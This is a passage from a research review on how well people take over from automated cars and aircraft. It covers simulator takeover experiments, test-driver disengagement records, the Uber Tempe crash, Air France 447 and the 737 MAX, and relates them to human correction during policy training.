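In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues measured drivers' understanding by their eye movements rather than their memory. One group of drivers was in control throughout. The others spent more than a minute on a task inside the car, told not to look at the road, and then had to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. A latent hazard is a place where danger could emerge, such as a spot where a pedestrian might be hidden. A driver who understands the scene will look there. The drivers who were in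 control throughout detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those with 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers coming back from automation needed at least 8 seconds to catch up.

This is fairly close to the ideal comparison of one state reached in two ways, because the main difference between the groups was what they had been doing in the minute before. But Samuel and colleagues took away both the view of the road and control of the steering wheel. Someone who watches a robot arm continuously has given up control but kept the view, and might lose much less. The result applies more directly to a supervisor who looks after several machines and turns to one when an alarm goes off.

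Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, cite a similar result by Vlakveld and colleagues (2018), who tested 50 people on a simulated drive of about 45 minutes with eight latent hazards. The participants played a game on a tablet until the car asked them to take over, either 4 or 6 seconds before they had to drive manually. Drivers given 4 seconds looked at 29 percent of the hazards on average, while those given 6 seconds looked at 47 percent. It isn't clear how many of the misses were due to automation, since neither group drove manually throughout and ordinary drivers overlook latent hazards too.

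The 2020 experiment by Lu and colleagues tested whether people who understand less also choose worse actions, using 32 participants and a new set of clips. Some clips ended with a stationary car about 20 metres ahead, too close to stop for. Before rebuilding the scene, participants had five seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking only, and leaving the automation in control. The correlations between how well they rebuilt the scene and how often they chose correctly were only low to moderate. So people who have less than the 7 to 12 seconds from the earlier experiment don't necessarily choose badly. Someone who misses half the traffic can still swerve the right way if they saw the car in the next lane.

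A hazard made little difference to how well people rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips, where it made their maps worse. The researchers think the hazard kept people from looking in the rear-view mirror. This is bad for corrections, because supervisors most need to look in the right place when they have the least time.

Awareness also depends on the person, the traffic, the design of the car and the side task. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 experiments, lists 23 such factors.

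### What awareness and spare capacity predict

The seven-second experiment by Liang and colleagues compared situation awareness and spare capacity as predictors of takeovers. Spare capacity is how capable a driver feels of handling the takeover minus how demanding the takeover is. The researchers measured both with questionnaires after each run and with eye tracking. They discarded 47 of 513 takeovers, some because the driver had taken control before the request, and trained statistical models on the remaining 466. The first models predicted the takeovers from facts about the driver, such as age, experience and driving style. The researchers then added awareness or spare capacity to see how much the predictions changed.

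Drivers with higher awareness responded sooner to the request to take over, especially in their most reflexive reactions. Spare capacity was more closely related to the quality of the takeover, as measured by drivers' ratings and the car's path. These results support assessing the timing of a correction separately from its quality. A supervisor who follows the machine closely may step in promptly but still handle the situation poorly because it overwhelms them.

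The direction of cause is uncertain here. Drivers filled in the questionnaires after the takeover, and those who had just got past the crash smoothly may have remembered the task as easier, and their awareness as better, than they really were. Eye tracking doesn't have this weakness, but it measures where people look, and a person can look at a car without thinking about it.

### Errors that come without a request

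In most of these experiments, the car beeps when something is wrong to request that the driver take over. Researchers have studied silent failures much less. Only 34 of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected come from conditions without a request. When the same experiment tests both conditions, drivers take over about 0.6 seconds faster with a request. Across all the experiments, the average is slightly lower without a request, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but experiments without requests mostly use partial automation, where drivers are already watching the road.

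The problem is older than automated cars. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. After the expert system failed, people made decisions more slowly when the automation had left them with low situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept strongly influenced how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it, which can affect people even while they are looking at the right screen. A follow-up by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), examined levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep people involved.

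A later driving experiment by Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers whose cruise control failed silently took longer to brake than drivers who had been controlling the speed themselves. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes two models that reproduce the delay. In one, the driver's evidence of a problem, such as the car in front appearing larger, builds up more slowly under automation. In the other, the driver expects the automation to brake, and so discounts any apparent growth that would normally occur before it brakes. If the second model is right, closer attention wouldn't remove the whole delay, because even an attentive driver would give the automation time to brake.

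Mole and colleagues studied a situation much like the drifting car at the start of this report. In their simulator, a car steered itself around a bend. At some point in each 15-second run, its steering acquired a constant error, without any signal to the driver, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. The driver had to keep the car on the road, taking control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers varied how fast the car drifted, from barely noticeable to urgent, and in some runs the driver also had to listen for target letters and count them.

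Their main measure was the time to lane crossing, meaning how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody steered. If the lane edge is 4.7 seconds away when the error begins and the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, 3.2 seconds remain. This measure accounts for how fast the car is drifting, which matters because a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could be comfortable in a slow drift but disastrous in a fast one.

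Drivers responded more slowly to milder failures, and their response times varied more. A slow drift gives them more time to respond, as a long time budget does. But this delay is a problem for training a policy, because people tend to wait at the start of a small drift, when a correction would teach the policy most. Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate plausible failures, including the full variation within and between drivers, and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. A simulation based only on the average driver would have missed many of these outcomes.

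When a car drifts faster, even a prompt reaction can come too late. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a partially automated car that reached its limits in a bend. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to move their hands to the wheel, and none of them kept the car in its lane.

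The experiment closest to a supervisor's job is probably the one in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). In it, 48 drivers supervised a partially automated car in a simulated city. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car made a mistake and kept driving without signalling a problem. For example, it would fail to detect a pedestrian or plan a path straight through roadworks. In three of the events the hazard was in plain view, and in the other three it was hidden at first, for example a pedestrian behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds beforehand.

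In 14.5 percent of events, the driver never took over. When drivers did take over, they had an average of 1.1 seconds left, which means most of the available time had already passed. This lead time shouldn't be compared directly with takeover time, which is a different quantity. Lead time was about a second longer when the hazard was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day. The odds of taking over at all were roughly nine times higher for visible hazards and fifteen times lower at night.

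For three quarters of the drivers, the windscreen displayed the objects the car had detected, the path it planned to take, or both, so an attentive driver could notice that a pedestrian had no box around them. Showing the detected objects raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness, and drivers who gave higher ratings were more likely to take over and did so earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays worked by improving awareness. The support for this is mixed, because the type of display had no significant effect on takeovers in their main regression, and the benefit appears only in an analysis that traces it through the awareness ratings. Drivers gave those ratings after each event, when they already knew whether they had missed something.

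The 14.5 percent may understate the rate in real supervision. Participants had been through a practice failure, so they knew the car could miss things, and they met six failures in a single session. The published counts also cover only 218 events, although 48 drivers with six failures each would make 288. A takeover counted as a success once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way. The simulation then paused, so the results don't show whether the driver would have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

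### What simulators can't show

Drivers can't be hurt in a simulated crash, and Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers who feel little risk may take their time, which would make simulated takeovers slower than real ones. Practice and the expectation of a failure speed drivers up. Liang, Calvert and van Lint note that averages from real cars can differ a lot from those in simulators. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to the road than its size, so it is reasonable to believe that holding a phone slows people down there too, but less reasonable to expect the delay to be 1.33 seconds.

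Many of the participants are also young. In the 2019 meta-analysis, nearly half of the experiments that reported ages had participants who averaged 30 or younger, and everyone in the first video-clip experiment was between 20 and 31. Their youth may matter less for robot training, where the supervisors are often students as well.

The shortness of the experiments is harder to fix. The automation ran for 30 to 60 seconds before each request in the seven-second experiment, and for less than 15 seconds before each drift in the one with the paddle. People can stay alert for that long. Someone who supervises a fairly good policy may wait an hour or a week for an error, and a laboratory can't easily pay 50 people to wait that long.

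The slowest responses are also too rare to appear in the data. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and give the 99.999th percentile of takeover times as an example. Only one response in 100,000 would be that slow, and their experiments had 4,556 participants in total.

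## Driving experiments on missed and badly executed takeovers

Takeover times don't show whether a driver did the right thing, and they leave out drivers who did nothing. Some drivers watch a hazard approach without acting, some choose a bad manoeuvre, and some choose a reasonable one but carry it out clumsily. A car learning from them would get no correction, a wrong one or a distorted one. The most useful experiments also put people through the same event while they drive manually.

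### Watching the obstacle and not acting

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers on a track after half an hour of highly reliable automation. The test car seemed to steer and brake by itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was driving it with hidden controls. It followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour until that car swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The test car kept going and gave no warning.

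In two of the three experiments, with 76 drivers in total, the researchers explained beforehand that an object in the lane was among the system's limits and that the driver had to step in. Most of these drivers learned this in a classroom session. The car also displayed reminders when they looked away too long or too often. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the 76 drives to examine the last seconds. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the steering wheel, around half never began to steer, and none braked. Lack of time doesn't explain this very well, because the obstacle was visible for a few seconds as the car went over a crest, eleven seconds before reaching it, and the typical driver showed some sign of surprise with about seven and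 a half seconds to go.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act, because they thought the car would deal with it. In a follow-up analysis, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite having heard that it might not. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started steering 0.8 seconds later, as we would expect if they had noticed the obstacle and were waiting for the car to act.

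The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a bag they were looking at has a good reason to say they trusted the car. Inattention probably played a part too. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead in the preceding half hour, so some may have been slow to work out what they were seeing.

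Carmakers often try to keep drivers engaged by requiring them to hold the wheel. Thirty of the 76 drivers had to do this and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. Nine of them crashed (30 percent), compared with 12 of the 46 who could let go (26 percent). Pipkorn and colleagues found no significant difference in when the two groups began to steer, either. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and holding the wheel might help more with other errors. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers intervened more successfully when the car made those who ignored attention reminders put their hands on the wheel.

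Neither analysis includes people who drove manually, some of whom might also respond badly to an obstacle that appears three seconds ahead. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with less sudden hazards. Its 48 participants drove through a simulated city both manually and with partial automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. Pedestrians stepped into the road and an oncoming car turned across it.

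Drivers looked at these hazards equally early in both conditions, but they acted later under automation. The delay was 0.97 seconds for a pedestrian crossing from the left, 0.64 seconds for one crossing from the right and 1.05 seconds for the turning car. When driving manually, they often slowed or steered before the hazard had fully developed, and they were more likely to respond to pedestrians who walked up to the kerb and then stopped.

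The researchers had told participants that this system couldn't detect hazards at all, so a belief that the car would brake is a less obvious explanation here. The drivers also had to move their hands and feet to the controls, and the researchers had told them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait. Some of the early responses in manual driving may have been ordinary steering, since a turn of two degrees counted as a response. But the result shows that tracking a supervisor's eyes is not enough to know whether the supervisor will make a correction.

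### Overreacting and choosing the wrong manoeuvre

Drivers who do act may choose badly, especially when they are short of time. Gold and colleagues recorded both what drivers did in a takeover and how fast they did it. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees travelled at 120 kilometres an hour in an automated car while working on a visually demanding task. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a crash. At the same moment, the car signalled the driver to take over, either five or seven seconds before it would have hit the crash. Another 17 people drove the same route manually and came upon the crash without a warning sound. The next lane was empty, so everyone could steer around the crash.

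The researchers measured how hard each driver braked and swerved by the highest acceleration of the car in any direction.

| Time before impact | After automation | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6.8 m/s² (15 drivers) | 2.9 m/s² (5 drivers) |
| 7 seconds | 5.7 m/s² (13 drivers) | 1.8 m/s² (8 drivers) |

Drivers coming back from automation therefore made manoeuvres two to three times as harsh. They also braked more, which Gold and colleagues interpret as a way of gaining time to decide. Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. On a real motorway, a full stop could have endangered the vehicles behind. Only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The next lane was empty, so the experiment doesn't show whether this would have caused collisions.

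These differences aren't due to automation alone, since the manual drivers had been paying attention to the road and the others had not. The manual groups are also very small. The experiment still supports the idea that people choose worse actions when they take back control, and a car that copied them would learn to stop abruptly or leave the carriageway when an ordinary lane change would be enough.

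Roche and colleagues studied drivers taking over while the car is in the middle of its own manoeuvre, which is closer to correcting a policy. Drivers who intervened during critical braking tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily (2020). Those who intervened during a critical lane change tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit an obstacle (2022). Both experiments required drivers to intervene, so they don't show which drivers would have chosen to.

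In the doctoral thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) raises a problem with comparisons like the one by Gold and colleagues. When the request and the hazard arrive together, a driver coming from automation spends the first seconds looking up and reaching for the wheel, while a manual driver can respond at once. The driver coming from automation therefore starts the manoeuvre closer to the obstacle and has to make it harsher, even if their judgement and steering are unimpaired.

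This can't explain everything in the table, though. Drivers who took over from automation with a seven-second budget had more time left after their first input than manual drivers with five seconds, but their manoeuvres were about twice as harsh, at 5.7 against 2.9 m/s². The manual group had only five people, so this is suggestive at best.

*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test-track experiment in which the request to take over came five to seven seconds before the hazard became visible. Seventeen drivers steered through a narrow passage of traffic cones at 60 to 70 kilometres an hour, once after driving manually and twice after automated driving, during which they played a game on a tablet. Nobody crashed. After automation, the drivers began to steer at about the same time as in manual driving or earlier, and their speeds and accelerations were only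 slightly higher. They all did the manual run first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from automation. Steering through the cones was also much less urgent than avoiding a crash at motorway speed. Still, drivers who have a few seconds to get ready seem to drive only a little worse after automation.

### Steering clumsily after taking over

A driver may choose the right manoeuvre and still need time to steer well. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports how long this took for 37 drivers on a simulated motorway with gentle curves. On one drive, the automation switched off for a minute after every six minutes. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. For each five-second interval in the first minute of manual driving, the researchers measured how much the car moved about in its lane and how many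 small, quick steering corrections the driver made.

For about ten seconds, drivers made few corrections and the car moved little in its lane. Then both measures rose sharply, and they settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers take 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and around 40 seconds to control the car stably. The first figure is much longer than typical takeover times, but nothing on this road forced the drivers to hurry. They may also have made few corrections at first because the car was already in the middle of its lane.

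Drivers did somewhat better when the system switched off at regular intervals than when it was designed to switch off while they were looking away from the road. Their eyes were steadier on the road after the regular switch-offs, while after the other kind their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to predictability, because drivers using the second system were also looking away when they had to take over.

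The well-known 40-second figure is shaky. Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance*, object that it was estimated by eye from where the curves flatten out, without a statistical test. Using their own method, they found that lane position took up to 22 seconds to return to normal. Recovery took longer after a harder mental task. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment on public roads in which all drivers steadied within five seconds.

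Merat and colleagues also did not include a fully manual drive, so we don't know how much the same people would have wandered in their lane without automation. An experiment by Navarro and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues summarise, did include a manual comparison. Drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle swung further to the side and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering throughout.

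Even if drivers need closer to five seconds than forty to steady their steering after a takeover, the delay matters for human-gated training. Kelly and colleagues' scheme stores what the driver does from the moment of takeover, and many takeovers are short, so a large share of the stored steering could come from the period when the driver is least steady.

One reason for clumsy steering is that the car may respond differently from when the driver last held the wheel. At high speed, a small turn of the wheel moves the car sideways much faster than at low speed. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, imitated this with a real car on a track. According to Kubota (2016) in Stanford News, 22 people drove a 15-second course with a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. After four such runs, the researchers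 changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so drivers had to turn the steering wheel only two degrees, rather than 15, to turn the road wheels by one degree.

The drivers knew about the change and could try out the steering on the straight before the lane change, but they still steered badly. Popular Science's *New study* quotes Lene Harbott, one of the researchers, as saying that they "tended to overshoot the first big maneuver" and had to correct for it. They adapted over ten runs, but when the normal steering ratio came back, they turned the wheel too little and had to adapt again. None of them missed a turn. By contrast, a change in the force needed to turn the wheel required no period of adaptation.

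Ilana Nisky, another member of the team, explains the result by the difference between explicit and implicit learning. A driver can know that the steering is more sensitive but still has to practise turning the wheel to learn how far to turn it. Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019), in *Getting back into the loop*, develop this into a general account of takeovers. A driver sees the effect of each steering movement and adjusts the next one, which keeps their steering matched to the speed and the road surface. Automation interrupts this process. If the car has meanwhile sped up and it has started to rain, the driver takes over with movements suited to a lower speed and a dry road.

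The change in steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 is extreme, and nobody in the experiment kept driving while the steering changed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the interruption worsens steering. But even a supervisor who had watched the road perfectly would have had no practice with the new steering, and more warnings or better displays wouldn't provide that practice.

### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

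Researchers have mostly judged takeovers by reaction time. Mole and colleagues, whose review draws on 53 papers about takeovers, note that the processes behind good steering remain relatively unexplored. This gap matters because, as Pipkorn and colleagues point out, takeover time hasn't been shown to predict how well people drive afterwards. A driver can spend several seconds looking around and then respond promptly and smoothly when the hazard appears.

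Gold and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a shorter time budget makes drivers' decisions faster but generally worse. Drivers with five seconds first braked after 2.1 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds after 3.1. The seven-second group used the extra time before acting to look in the mirrors more often, and still had about a second more left for the manoeuvre itself. The difference in acceleration between the groups was not statistically significant, so the conclusion that decisions were worse rests mainly on the needless stops, the swerves onto the hard shoulder and the missed checks.

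Pipkorn found that drivers on public roads looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. Drivers need some of this time for tasks such as checking the instruments. But if takeover time were measured up to the moment the driver switches off the automation, a driver who is looking at the dashboard would count as having taken over.

### Whether better automation makes worse supervisors

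Many of these researchers refer to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Victor and colleagues interpret one of its ironies as being that people pay less attention to a system the better it works, and so become less able to take over when it fails. This would be a serious problem for a loop like DAgger with a human supervisor. In the worked example earlier, as the learner gets better, a smaller share of wrong labels is enough to cancel the advantage of corrections. If supervisors also get worse as the learner improves, corrections are even more likely to lose that advantage.

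"Better" automation can mean automation that does more of the task or that fails less often. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined the first kind in a meta-analysis of experiments on different degrees of automation. In Pipkorn's summary, their results suggest that the more of a task we automate, the worse people perform it manually afterwards. Strand and colleagues found that drivers responded worse to a hazard when the car had been controlling both speed and steering than when it had been controlling only speed, but other driving experiments found little or no such difference.

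There is less evidence for the second meaning. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, separately varied how capable the car's steering assistance was and how capable training led drivers to think it was. Each of the 96 drivers later faced a surprise event on a test track, in which either the car drifted out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view. Neither the real capability nor the training affected how fast they responded. Several drivers in every condition didn't brake for the slow vehicle and left the braking to the cruise control.

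Before the surprise, drivers whose training had raised their expectations of the system took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, whether or not the system justified those expectations. Afterward, drivers in all groups kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more. So seeing a single error can make supervisors more careful, at least for the rest of the session, but people supervising a machine that rarely errs get few such reminders.

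The session took about four hours, which is too short to show what months with a reliable system would do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, ran a longer trial, described in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020). Over four weeks with a car that could centre itself in its lane, drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or busy themselves with something else. This result comes from only ten drivers, and the institute recalculated it after finding errors in how it had coded the video.

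Shorter experiments on time spent with automation have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which Greenlee and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, performance did not differ significantly between partial automation and manual driving, but it declined more steeply under automation as the drive went on. Bourrelly and colleagues found worse driving after a longer period of automation, while Feldhütter and colleagues found no significant effect. In the experiment with the traffic cones, running the automation for 14 minutes rather than 4.5 made little difference.

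Pipkorn's thesis dissents most clearly, reporting that its experiments on test tracks and public roads could not confirm the severe effects seen in simulators. One of these experiments repeated the event with the obstacle behind the lead car, but used a system that took full responsibility for the driving and asked the driver to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. Nobody crashed. These drivers had been free to look away, yet they did better than the earlier drivers, who had less automation. Pipkorn attributes this to the clear and timely request, which leaves people in no doubt about who has to act.

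That remedy only works if the car recognises its own limits several seconds ahead, and a policy that is still learning may not.

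## Takeovers in deployed cars and aircraft

Companies that test automated cars on public roads employ safety drivers to take over from them, a job close to the supervisor's in human-gated training. Airline pilots take over when an autopilot disconnects. The records of these takeovers are less complete than laboratory data, but they cover professionals who faced real danger, sometimes after hours of waiting for something to go wrong.

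### What test drivers' takeover times measure

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report their disengagements, the occasions when the automation stops driving. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), the early reports also had to state how long the driver took to take manual control. These times are hard to compare with simulator times, and there are several reasons to expect them to be shorter.

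One reason is that safety drivers are paid to watch the road, while many people in simulators were reading or playing a game when they were asked to take over. Uber gave its safety drivers three weeks of training, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It told them to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. A driver who did so would have nothing to put down before taking over and would barely have to move to reach the controls.

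The threshold for a takeover is also lower in deployed cars than in experiments. The automation in Uber's cars switched off as soon as the operator steered, braked or accelerated, or pushed down a knob. An experiment like Gold's measures the time until the driver has clearly steered or braked.

A bigger problem is deciding when to start timing. If the car sounds an alert, the company can time the driver from the alert. When a driver steps in unprompted, the company has to choose another starting point, and the measured time may leave out the seconds before the driver noticed the error. No takeover time is recorded for a driver who never notices the error.

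In the road tests, drivers can wait longer between disengagements than is practical in a laboratory. Company filings for September 2014 to November 2016 list 5,328 disengagements in about 1.1 million miles, or one every 210 miles on average. A driver in city traffic could therefore go a whole shift without one.

As the systems improved, a growing share of takeovers depended on a person deciding to step in without being asked. DEKRA's *many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* finds that in California's reports for 2014 to 2019, disengagements initiated by the system became rarer as the cars covered more miles, while those initiated by drivers rose slightly. The researchers suggest that drivers may have trusted the technology less or learned its limits.

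### The test-car death in Tempe

Accident investigators can reconstruct a takeover in far more detail than a company's annual report does, but they can't tell how often takeovers fail, because people rarely investigate successful ones. Their reports are most informative when they also describe what the same people did on another occasion, or how other people responded to the same fault.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video of the operator.

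| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay put or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane, plans to steer around it | Looking down |
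| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Automation switches off at 39 mph | Steers left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to recognise a real hazard, but the car gave no signal when the delay began.

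The NTSB calculated from braking tests at the site that an operator could have stopped the car by braking fully about two seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency about 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded the alert about 0.2 seconds before, too late for an operator who waited for it to stop in time. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber switched them off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get past.

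An operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB concludes would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That may be a little optimistic, since more than a quarter of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' track experiments hit an obstacle they were looking at.

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road a lap earlier. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. The agency had already found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of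 two crashes involving partially automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

Uber had made complacency more likely. It cut the operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely watched the videos of them. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

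About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later without incident. In the crash, she steered 0.18 seconds after the alert. Judged by takeover time alone, her response in the fatal crash would look far better, although she was probably reacting to the sight of the pedestrian and not to the alert.

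Uber's procedures also show what a company can record about a takeover for its engineers. When an operator took control, a tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds. "Critical" meant a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" meant a harmless one, usually odd behaviour by the system. The operator later reported the event to a supervisor, and Uber's staff regularly reviewed recorded video as part of development. Such a tag records when the takeover happened and roughly why, but not what the car should have done. In one earlier incident, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Steering away could have been a mistake or the best choice available.

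The operator's timing would be a poor guide too. In an emergency, Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. A car that copied takeovers made under this rule would learn to swerve at the last moment, even when slowing down a few seconds earlier might have been enough to avoid the collision.

### Air France flight 447

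On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation bureau BEA, describes the takeover. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge of a plane cruising at about 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot responsible for flying said "I have the controls" and began to steer by hand.

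He responded promptly but pulled the nose up, which set off a brief stall warning five seconds after the disconnection. This warning sounds when the wings are close to meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. At 11 seconds, the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. He noticed that the plane was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

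Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning sounded again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling up, although only lowering the nose could have brought the plane back within its limits. The plane rose to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection, it was losing about 10,000 feet a minute, and it hit the sea less than three minutes later.

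The co-pilots had realised within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the speeds. But the cockpit screen listed other failures and had no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. Both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator some months earlier, but with different symptoms, and neither called for the procedure. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all the speed displays agreed again. By then, the long stall warning had been sounding for about 15 seconds.

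The autopilot had left the plane in a fairly ordinary state. It was in slight turbulence, near the highest altitude it could fly, with thrust somewhat too low for level flight. The pilots' own inputs created the much harder state that followed, so a hard state can't explain the first bad correction. BEA describes the inputs as abrupt and excessive, and attributes this to surprise, stress and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. The failure had also changed how the plane responded to the stick. The pilot rolled it from side to side while he adapted, rather like the drivers who overshot when researchers altered their steering ratio.

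The bureau also studied earlier flights in which A330s and similar A340s temporarily lost their speed readings while cruising. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and nearly all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Those crews survived, so skipping the manoeuvre does not by itself explain why flight 447 crashed, though an investigator who looked only at that flight could easily have concluded that it did.

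### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft designers have to estimate how well people will correct a failure. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing did this for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people.

On the 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor was wrong on both flights that crashed. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. They had to use a separate pair of cut-out switches to stop it permanently.

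Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. The guidance didn't specify how many seconds counted as "immediate". This assumption is much like the one in the theory of learning from interventions, that the supervisor responds at once to whatever the system does.

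Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered the control column's stall-warning shake and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to pick out the stabilizer's movement amid these alarms and decide which procedure to do first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this.

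The NTSB used preliminary accident reports to compare three flights with the same kind of sensor fault. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but didn't fully reverse the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cut-out switches after MCAS had activated twice, as the procedure required. But the plane was still set to point its nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. From the recorded data, they seem to have turned the switches back on later. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the plane dived.

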